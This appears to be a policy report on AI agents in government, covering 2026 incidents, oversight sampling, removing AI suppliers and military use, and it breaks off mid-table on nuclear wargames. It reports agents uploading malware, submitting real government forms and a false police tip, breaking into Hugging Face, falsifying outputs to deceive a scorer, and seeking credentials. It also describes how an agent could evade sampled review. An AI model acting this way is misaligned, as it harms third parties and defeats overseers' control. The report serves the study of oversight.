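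Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library that most Python software comes from. Being misinformed is a reasonable excuse for a model that attacks a target it believes is a dummy, but Anthropic's own later assessment weakens that excuse in this case. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the situation a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make this plainer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions.

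Anthropic found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, it found a fourth in a batch it had overlooked. METR is now investigating. SecurityWeek reports that further analysis found nothing as severe. The wider search eventually covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

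On 9 October, Anthropic published a report on milder cases, some of which involved government websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes them. In one test, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool and ran commands on the university's server to finish its calculations. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had accidentally closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page.

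At least one case happened in ordinary work rather than in a test designed to provoke misbehaviour. A researcher at Anthropic was using Mythos 5 when the model queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. This is closer to what an agency might see from an office assistant, though the harm was slight.

On 18 July, Haiku 4.5 was doing practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It submitted a tip saying that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was making up example content and did not intend to deceive.

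The police system's ordinary spam filter caught the tip, so no detective received it. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes the police as calling the delay "unacceptable". If the police had used the same model to sort tips, an invented sentence might have gone into the case file without passing through any filter.

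Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* (in Russian). All 20 were incomplete, and the department did not consider them. The article also reports that OpenAI's agents interacted in unintended ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

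Anthropic says the October cases had "minimal real-world impact". It has cut off internet access in its internal evaluations. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the White House responded by requiring AI companies to notify anyone affected by such incidents. Even agencies that have not adopted AI now have to deal with other people's AI agents.

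### How often agents overstep in ordinary use

METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The cases are therefore not isolated, but the count doesn't show how often they occur relative to the enormous number of tasks these companies' models carry out.

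The available rates of misbehavior are mostly low. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos Preview, gives results from the company's automated monitoring. The model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (single pieces of output) and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception.

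These percentages look tiny beside AISI's 8.2%, but the units differ. AISI counted whole runs, and an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one run. If a run took 500 completions, and each had an independent chance of 0.01% of getting round a restriction, the chance for the run would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^500 ≈ 4.9%.

The true figure could be much lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit and violations probably cluster in a few difficult runs. Still, an agency that reads "fewer than one in 10,000" in a supplier's brochure would need to ask what the supplier counted.

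Anthropic initially found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or roughly 0.002%, which is thousands of times lower than AISI's rate. Anthropic counted compromised organisations across many tests, while AISI counted every unsanctioned action on one very hard challenge. What people count and how hard they push the model can evidently change the rate that much.

Developers also rate their models' alignment, usually by comparing them with other models. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be roughly as aligned as Claude Opus 4.8, slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview, and more aligned than all other earlier Claude models and other developers' models. Mythos 5 then accounted for 17 of the 19 actions at AISI, so its good ranking did not mean that it would stay within its limits. Both findings can be true, since AISI used one kind of task with some safeguards off, and a more capable model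 may get further with a bad idea than a weaker one.

Safeguards and training seem to help. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18% to 25% of tests where researchers wrote the opening of the model's response, compared with 40% to 48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new filter that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks them before they take effect and alerts a person. In its recent internal tests, the company also found no case of a model breaking out of a properly configured environment.

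Anthropic said in an October report that alignment training "is not yet sufficient or fully robust on its own", according to *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review. An agency should take a developer's word for this, since the developer has a commercial incentive to say the opposite.

### Persistence or a desire for power

The 2026 incidents are mainly evidence of persistence. AISI concluded that its agents acted as they did to solve the challenge, and that deception was a by-product. At OpenAI, investigators used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The tools tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.

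The agents' attempts at concealment fit the same explanation. At least 7% of the transcripts contained output that agents had deliberately falsified, in what appeared to be small trials. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, writes that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They were trying to deceive the scorer. They also did not behave much like systems trying to ensure their own survival, since some ended their runs early for the sake of the group.

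However, the agents also sought power as a means to other goals, like the coffee-fetching agent in the example, without valuing it for its own sake. The classification tagged 66 of the 100 as interested in shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly, and by 13 July the group had administrator credentials for OpenAI's software repository.

As tasks get broader, a persistent agent may behave more like an ambitious one. A persistent agent told to raise national tax revenue can always find another database that would help, and its task never ends, so it could do a great deal of harm without wanting power.

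So far the only evidence of agents resisting replacement comes from fictional scenarios like those of 2025. That is weak evidence that deployed models aim to avoid replacement, but the 2026 incidents are not strong evidence that they don't. The agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether its agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. A patient system that wanted power would also have little reason to reveal itself for a benchmark score.

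Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence, and thought it might be the last. I think the evidence supports a narrower conclusion for government, which is to reject any plan that relies on an agent to respect a limit simply because someone has stated it. The evidence doesn't show that current agents are trying to take over.

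### A test for a benefits office

An agency cannot use AISI's 8.2% rate to predict how an agent would behave in a benefits office. The office would probably use a different model with its filters on, and its agent would have no reason to attack a network. Processing claims is also much easier than the security challenge. But the agent would hold real authority over claimants and handle far more than 122 cases, so even a much lower rate could produce more victims.

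To get a rate that applies, the agency would have to test the system it plans to use, with the same model version, instructions, tools, permissions and filters, on a copy of its own casework software. The test cases should resemble real claims and include some that the agent cannot finish in the permitted way. In the claim that depends on a payment from the claimant's brother, the agent might need proof that the money was a loan. The permitted step is to write to the claimant and wait two weeks. An agent that overstepped might look up the brother's tax record through a login that happens to give access to it, or falsely record that the proof had arrived.

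Such blocked cases can dominate the result. If b is the share of blocked cases, and the agent oversteps at rate x in ordinary cases and y in blocked ones, the overall rate is

(1 − b) × x + b × y.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of cases are blocked, and that the agent oversteps in 0.01% of ordinary cases and 5% of blocked ones. The overall rate is then about 0.11%, and roughly nine in ten violations come from blocked cases. A test that used only complete, tidy files would find a rate of 0.01% and miss the violations in blocked cases. The agency could also easily lower the rate in blocked cases by giving the agent a permitted way to give up, such as passing the case to an official without penalty.

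The test would need many cases. If an agent completes n independent cases without overstepping once, the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is about 3 ÷ n. A clean record over 122 cases would therefore rule out only rates above about 2.5%. To rule out rates above one in 10,000, the agency would need about 30,000 clean cases, and an office with a million claims a year could still see up to 100 violations. Testers would have to stop the agents from leaving each other messages, or the cases would not be independent.

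They would also need records that the agent cannot alter, taken from the systems it acts on. Because models can recognise tests, the agency should follow the simulation with a trial on live claims in which the agent prepares its actions but none takes effect. If the agent oversteps more often in the live trial than in the simulation, the agency should not rely on the simulated rate.

A single violation rate would still combine very different failures. Reading a brother's tax record is a breach of privacy that the agency can investigate and correct. An agent that widened its own permissions or altered the record of its actions would make later violations harder for the agency to find. The agency should count cases of this second kind separately and halt the rollout after a single confirmed one, even if the overall rate is low.

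## Can officials supervise AI systems, and remove them if they must?

An agency can halt a rollout after a serious violation only if somebody notices the violation and the agency can do its work without the AI. Everyone who accepts some AI in government relies on both abilities, from advocates of fast adoption to people who fear a takeover but would let an agent renew taxi licences. If officials lack either ability, a fault that should have been temporary could last.

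### What people catch when they check an algorithm

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines three forms of human supervision. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a person over the loop sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall performance. An official who must approve every refusal of a housing claim is in the loop. Once the agency lets the system settle small claims alone, its officials can at best be on the loop for those claims.

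Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for people to oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an agency can escape the restriction by having somebody sign each decision. Fourteen emphasise that officials may disagree with the algorithm. The other seven require "meaningful" oversight, but none defines the term precisely enough for an agency to know whether its oversight qualifies. In the vast majority of the research Green reviewed, people could not reliably do the checking these policies expect.

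Automation bias is part of the reason. London police who were supposed to check a live facial recognition system's matches judged them correct three times as often as they were. But officials can also make things worse by overruling an algorithm. American judges frequently overrode risk scores that favoured releasing a defendant, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. How often officials overrule a system is therefore a poor measure of oversight unless somebody also checks whether they were right.

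The obvious remedies have had disappointing results. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes led people to trust it more even when it was wrong, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. In Green's view, the problem is that an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes.

Human oversight can also protect the wrong people from blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The chief and the system's suppliers had far more influence over that error rate than the detective did.

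Green's conclusion may be too pessimistic about experienced officials. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that many studies of automation bias paid online workers to do small tasks they knew and cared little about, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their real work found much weaker evidence of the bias or none at all. The online workers had a reason to rush, because they earned more by finishing more tasks. But an expert official who must approve 240 claims a day is also under pressure to rush.

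Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. The participants corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, and also when they already had a favourable view of AI. An agency could therefore improve its oversight a little by making recommendations as quick to reject as to accept.

A military experiment gives more reason for hope. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. The cadets then usually received advice, which they were told came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to identify the aircraft, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for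 members of the public of similar age and education. The researchers think military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but cannot prove it.

Skill at the task could also explain the difference. In practice rounds without advice, the cadets got 77% of the answers right and the public got 52%, barely better than tossing a coin. People who could not tell the aircraft apart had little reason to stand by their first answer. If skill made the difference, an official's ability to decide claims without help may protect claimants better than a course on the dangers of AI.

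The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. It is generally sensible to trust a well-tested system more, but in this experiment the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the claim about testing was no guide to its accuracy. A supplier's unfounded claim about testing could sway officials in the same way.

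One promising design, according to Green, has people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. He also wants agencies to publish a justification for each algorithm, including evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. Requiring evidence would have more effect than another law calling for "meaningful" review, because agencies would have to measure what their reviewers catch.

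### Two officials disagree

At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said that cuts to staff and contract support had made it "untenable" for his department to keep a human in the loop, according to Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back.

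Rojas would let agents run without a person only in an agency that had analysed its networks, isolated the exposed parts and adopted a good system for managing risk. He said agents should have minimal privileges and that he would not give one his own access rights (MeriTalk, 2026). He also wanted continuous monitoring and called for national rules on AI.

Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, took the other side. He said a human always has to be in the loop and that his agency was following this approach. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, because whoever hands it over is still responsible for what happens.

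The two men may have had different work in mind. Much of what an IT security lead automates, such as scanning a network for faults, is easy to repeat if it goes wrong. A border agency can detain a traveller or seize a shipment. It would be reasonable to have an official approve every detention but not every network scan.

Neither of them offered evidence that his approach works. Phogat did not say how many decisions each of his reviewers handles, and a reviewer with too many cases gives little protection. Rojas's approach depends on agents accurately reporting what they have done. At the same event, a representative of the security company Fortinet recommended that agencies put monitoring outside the agent and give staff a kill switch. Fortinet sells such controls, but the advice is sound, because an agent that controls its own records can hide its mistakes.

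### What it takes to review 100,000 decisions

Rojas is right that reviewing everything takes a lot of people. If AI agents at a national benefits agency made 100,000 decisions a day, spending three minutes reviewing each one would take 5,000 hours. That would require 625 people working eight hours without a break.

The agency could review a random 1% instead. That is 1,000 decisions, which about six people could get through in a day. If ten of the day's decisions are seriously wrong, each has a 99% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance of catching at least one of them that day is

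1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

To raise the chance to 95%, the agency would have to review about 26% of all decisions, which takes 162 people.

A small sample is better at catching a fault that persists. If the system makes ten serious mistakes every day, the 1% sample has about a 95% chance of catching at least one within 30 days. By then, the system will have made 300. Sampling can therefore reveal that a system is faulty, but it does little for the people whose cases go wrong first unless the agency can find and reopen similar cases afterwards.

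The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every serious mistake they see. It also assumes that the mistakes have no pattern that affects the review. A truly random sample gives each mistake the same 1% chance of selection, however the mistakes are distributed, but a pattern can still lower the odds in several ways:

- **Mistakes that look right.** Suppose the system misreads the rule on family loans and gives a tidy reason each time. If reviewers recognise only one such mistake in five, the chance of catching any that day falls to about 2%.
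- **Mistakes in one place.** To save effort, the agency might pick one of its 100 equally busy offices at random and review everything that office handled. If all ten mistakes are in the same office, the chance of finding them is 1%.
- **Mistakes that avoid review.** A misaligned agent that could tell which decisions people would check might behave well in those and misbehave only in the rest. The chance would then be close to zero.

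A pattern can also help reviewers who know about it. If all ten mistakes are among 2,000 claims that involve a family loan, and the agency uses its 1,000 reviews on those claims, it has about a 99.9% chance of selecting at least one. A sensible agency would review some cases it already suspects and choose the rest at random, so that it can still find faults nobody has thought of. It should also choose the random cases after the agent has acted, so that the agent cannot predict which ones will be reviewed.

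### The Emirates' control tower

The UAE, which wants to move half of its government to AI agents within two years, plans to have AI help supervise those agents. Every federal AI agent must connect to a system that Al Olama, the country's AI minister, calls a control tower. According to Gulf News, he said that the tower logs each agent's actions and the "thoughts" behind them, and that AI systems and people continuously audit the logs to make sure no agent exceeds its authority.

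He compared the permissions planned for agents to those in banks, where employees have different limits and one person enters a transaction while another approves it. The second employee is a useful check because she has her own judgement and would go to prison for her own fraud. The design needs a similarly independent check, but an auditing system that runs on the same model as the agent it audits may share that agent's blind spots, as in the example of the fraudulent software firm.

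Auditors also need to treat the logged thoughts with caution. The logs may help them understand an agent's honest mistake, but agents can falsify what they write, as some of OpenAI's did during the attack on Hugging Face.

A government that keeps a central log of where all its AI agents are can find every copy of a faulty one, which many governments could not do today.

The public does not know how well the tower works. Al Olama did not say how many violations it had caught, how many false alarms it had raised or how quickly staff could stop an agent after a real alarm. The UAE could check by having testers deliberately make a few agents exceed their authority. It could then publish how many the auditors noticed and how long they took.

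### Why a working system is hard to remove

If officials supervising a benefits agency's AI system discover a serious fault, switching the system off may take a minute. But claims will keep arriving, and the agency will need another way to process them.

One obstacle to removing an AI system is dependence on its supplier. Over time, an agency's staff write instructions that suit one company's model, and contractors build other software around it. A replacement needs new instructions, new tests and a new security approval. The agency may also lack engineers who understand how the model connects to the other software, because the supplier's staff built those connections. Separately, a government that depends on a supplier may be less willing to regulate AI.

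An agency could also lose an AI system because the supplier goes bankrupt, retires the model or refuses to renew the contract. The agency would then face the same problem at a time it didn't choose.

AI systems become even harder to remove when staff lose the skills to work without them. Green cites earlier research showing that automation can weaken people's skills and make the rest of their job harder. A caseworker who has approved recommendations for three years may have forgotten how to question a claimant about a family loan. Newer colleagues may never have learned, and there may be nobody left in the office to teach them.

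Sometimes too few people remain to do the work without the AI system. Kahn and colleagues report that with Maven Smart System, a data platform that helps the US military identify targets, a unit of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the platform failed, those 20 people could not do the work of 2,000, even if they had all kept their skills.

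An agency can have enough skilled staff and still lack a fallback procedure. On the first day without the system, staff have to know which claims to handle first, who may approve them, where the files are and whether existing payments continue. If the rules require a risk score for every claim and only the missing system can produce one, the staff might have no lawful way to decide any claims.

### The Pentagon's order to stop using Claude

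In 2026, the US Department of Defense ordered its staff to stop using Anthropic's Claude, a rare public test of whether officials can remove an AI system. Anthropic was the first developer of advanced AI to have its tools deployed in agencies that did classified work, and the military relied on Claude to sort through large amounts of information.

The two sides had disagreed over who decides what the model may do. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes a court filing in which Anthropic says the department insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it offered to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Officials did not accept that a private supplier could dictate how the military used a product it had bought.

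The department also feared that Claude might stop working when it was needed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a memorandum by Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. He cited Anthropic's power to alter the model, and said that one of its executives had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

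On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. The company refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The same day, Hegseth announced a six-month phase-out. He also designated the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. On 6 March, the Defense Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, by 2 September.

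The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, which reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on 27 August. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, but accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

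On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic's motives did not matter under this law, because even a well-meaning supplier can be a risk if it limits what its product will do. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor who openly enforced the limits in its contract. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

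Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no secret access to models already running on national security systems, but the appeals court thought the risk remained, because Anthropic trains each new version and the department cannot keep using an old one while the technology advances. An agency that wants up-to-date models therefore has to keep trusting whoever trains them, even if it runs every copy on its own computers.

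Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, and the government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) argued from the full court's past decisions that it would probably rehear the case. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out.

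### How far use really ended

Removal took longer than Hegseth had planned. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements in early June, more than three months after Hegseth's order. On 10 September, after the deadline had passed, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

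On 5 October, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using all Anthropic products. That was 220 days after Hegseth's order and about a month past the 180-day limit. But people familiar with the work told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, for intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. Several said that Claude was embedded in Maven (MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

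This is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim that all the Maven work had moved months earlier. He had a reason to make the change sound easy, and the BBC's sources included contractors who may have preferred the old arrangement. Nobody outside the department can check which account is right, because the systems are classified.

Some use may have continued after October. When asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael said it was not using Claude for "war activities" or supply chain work, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer does not rule out other uses, such as finding weaknesses in computer networks. He had said in May that Anthropic's Mythos model was especially capable at that task.

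An order to remove a model also works only on the copies that managers know about. In October, WIRED alleged that a contractor from Accenture had connected a personal Claude agent to an unclassified Pentagon network, where it ran for about two months with administrative access and apparently sent passwords to an outside website. Accenture says that an independent investigation found the allegations had no merit (IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*). If the allegations are true, a department could announce that it had removed a model while an agent running on that model still had administrative access to a network.

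### Replacing a supplier and doing without AI

The Pentagon's experience shows that a large organisation can remove an AI model it relies on, but may need seven months to do so. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official and the lead researcher on the West Point experiment, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems are "not just plug and play". Contractors also faced a removal problem, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns those who rely on Claude in federal work to expect legal risk and disruption.

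The conditions for removing Claude were unusually favourable. The department had political backing, a large budget and several rival suppliers eager for the work. Claude did not resist, and the people who wanted to remove it were in charge. A welfare agency with one supplier and a tight budget might take much longer.

But the department could have taken less than seven months. The delay reflects how much it wanted to keep the work going while it changed suppliers. It allowed itself six months from the start, and it was fighting a war for much of that time, so commanders had a strong reason to keep a tool they found useful. If Claude had begun sending false intelligence, officials would presumably have cut it off within hours and accepted the damage.

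The department also replaced one set of AI models with others and never had to work without AI, so its experience is little evidence of whether analysts could do the work by hand. Changing suppliers removes a fault only if the new model does not share it. In July, agents from OpenAI, one of the replacement suppliers, had broken into Hugging Face. If the department had been trying to avoid agents that exceed their authority under pressure, moving from Anthropic to OpenAI would not obviously have helped.

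Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake even apart from the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. An agency that has several models can drop one more easily, but only if it regularly runs real work on each of them.

AI systems are also harder to remove when they are built into more of an office's work. An official told Vincent that GenAI.mil, the military's platform for everyday AI, could not read his inbox or let him build agents. Work that took him four hours on government computers took 20 minutes at home with his own Claude subscription. These limits made him less productive, but they also mean that his office could lose GenAI.mil tomorrow with little disruption. That will change once agents have access to everyone's email and files.

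### A practical standard

Officials can correct a system if they can prevent, interrupt or contain a harmful action in the time available, and if the work continues without the system. The first part compares two lengths of time. Let n be the time it takes to notice a problem, d the time to decide what to do and s the time to stop the action. Correction works if

n + d + s < h,

where h is the time before the harm becomes serious and hard to reverse.

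The slow step in stopping an AI system is sometimes noticing the problem and sometimes removing the system. When AISI's test agents acted against people on the open internet, staff took three days to notice and less than an hour to stop every run. Better monitoring would have made a difference, but a kill switch twice as fast would have made almost none. At the Pentagon, everyone knew which model had to be removed, and removing it was the slow part.

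An agency can sometimes allow more time to catch mistakes by delaying when decisions take effect. Suppose the benefits agency holds back every decision to stop a family's payments for 14 days. If its AI agents make ten serious mistakes a day and reviewers recognise the ones they see, checking a 1% sample of decisions gives about a 76% chance of catching at least one mistake before the first takes effect. Checking 5% raises that chance to more than 99.9%. The agency would pay some people for two weeks longer than it should, a modest cost if it can usually recover the money.

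The second part of the standard depends on having enough staff. If deciding a claim by hand takes 20 minutes, an agency would need more than 4,000 people to decide all 100,000 daily claims without AI, and no agency would keep that many in reserve. But perhaps only one claim in 20 is urgent. About 208 people could decide those 5,000 claims each day, provided that existing payments continued and the other claimants could wait.

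While the system worked, those 208 people could decide 5,000 randomly chosen claims from scratch each day, then compare their decisions with the system's. This would give the agency its 5% sample and keep the caseworkers in practice. It would also avoid much of the automation bias that Green describes, because they would decide each claim before seeing the system's answer. The 20 minutes and the one urgent claim in 20 are invented figures, but an agency could measure its own within a few weeks.

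The agency could then test the arrangement by switching the AI system off for a day, and later for a week. If urgent payments stop, the agency will learn this while it can still turn the system back on. If a minister refuses even a one-day test because it would be too disruptive, the minister has good reason to reduce the system's authority.

Some actions will fail the first part of the standard no matter how many people an agency employs. If an action's harm becomes irreversible within minutes, nobody can interrupt it in time, so a person has to approve the action beforehand, with enough time to judge it properly. If there is no time for that, the government should not delegate the action.

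## AI in military command and nuclear decisions

Nobody can call back a nuclear missile after launch, so an AI system could contribute to killing on a vast scale just by giving wrong information that people believe. It would not have to seek power or disobey anyone.

Armed forces use or might use AI to analyse intelligence, select targets, advise commanders in a crisis and launch weapons. In 2026 the US military used it heavily for intelligence and targeting. Public evidence about AI advice in a crisis comes almost entirely from simulations. No government has said it lets an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons.

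### Sorting intelligence

The US military collects far more images and messages than its analysts can review. It organises them mainly with Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir operates. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish summary of the BBC's reporting, says analysts used Maven to go through satellite images and drone footage. The data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors.

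AI only drafts these reports, as it does the summaries for Abu Dhabi's council, but a draft could leave out something vital, such as an analyst's doubt about whether the army still uses a certain building.

Outsiders can learn very little about military uses of AI. The Indian Express's *AI in warfare* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the US military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. None of the organisations involved had publicly confirmed this when the article appeared in February, and Reuters could not verify it. In its lawsuit against the Pentagon, Anthropic later filed press reports that named the operation, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The public still doesn't know what Claude did. It may have summarised messages, or it may have helped to plan the raid,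 where a mistake could have done much more harm.

Pentagon staff also use AI for everyday work through the general-purpose platform GenAI.mil. In September, Vincent reported early deployments of advanced models tuned for military use. Office software adds little to the risk of war by itself. But an officer preparing to brief a general could ask such a platform for options, and the general might receive an AI system's advice without anyone having decided to give AI that role.

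### Selecting targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven and Claude proposed hundreds of targets during the preparations, gave their exact coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* adds that Palantir's system recommends weapons, taking account of stocks and past performance, and assesses the legal grounds for a strike. Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reports a senior Pentagon official's claim that the military also used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI.

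*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Each check could have taken longer than 86 seconds, the average time between targets on the first day, because many people work at once and planners had prepared targets in advance. If each target needed an hour of an analyst's time, 125 analysts working eight-hour shifts could check 1,000 in a day. The public does not know how many people checked the targets or what they looked for.

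On the first day, a missile hit a school in southern Iran. Iranian state media said it killed 165 people, many of them children, though journalists could not verify the number. The school appeared to be near a barracks, and the US military said it was looking into the reports. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer said the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. His opinion is not evidence that AI selected the school, and a human planner using an old map could make the same mistake. But AI lets an army attack more targets before anyone finds a mistake. If 1% of 13,000 targets were wrong, the army would attack 130 places by mistake.

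The people who approve strikes may also defer to the system. David Leslie, an ethics professor who has watched demonstrations of military AI, warns of "cognitive off-loading", in which people feel detached from a strike's consequences because a machine did the analysis. This is closely related to automation bias, and tired staff with a long list of targets are probably especially prone to it.

Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said the systems generated as many valuable targets as possible but did not address whether more strikes would bring success. He thought leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Nine months after the first attack, Iran was still striking US forces in the region.

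This resembles Christiano's slow kind of failure, in which people pursue measurable results at the expense of everything else. Armies made this mistake long before AI, as when American commanders in Vietnam counted enemy dead as a sign of progress. AI makes the mistake easier to repeat because it greatly reduces the effort needed to produce whatever armies count.

Mistaken strikes on Iran are not an existential risk, because Iran has no nuclear weapons. But a nuclear power might see a strike that hit the wrong bunker as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

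### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied AI in nuclear crises by having language models play wargames. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), tested five models that are now several generations old. In each run, copies of one model governed eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. They could choose among 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated to some degree, often unpredictably. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

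*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The simulated and human teams agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers asked for a discussion among the players or just the team's decision. In the simulated discussions, the players barely interacted, and the models could not reproduce the influence of players' backgrounds and preferences. The simulations had no good equivalent of a human adviser who may change the others' minds.

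The most detailed of these experiments, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), used newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

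In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more extreme than the one the model chose. Only that model was told this was an accident.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. For each model, the table shows the share of its games in which it reached a given level.

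| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
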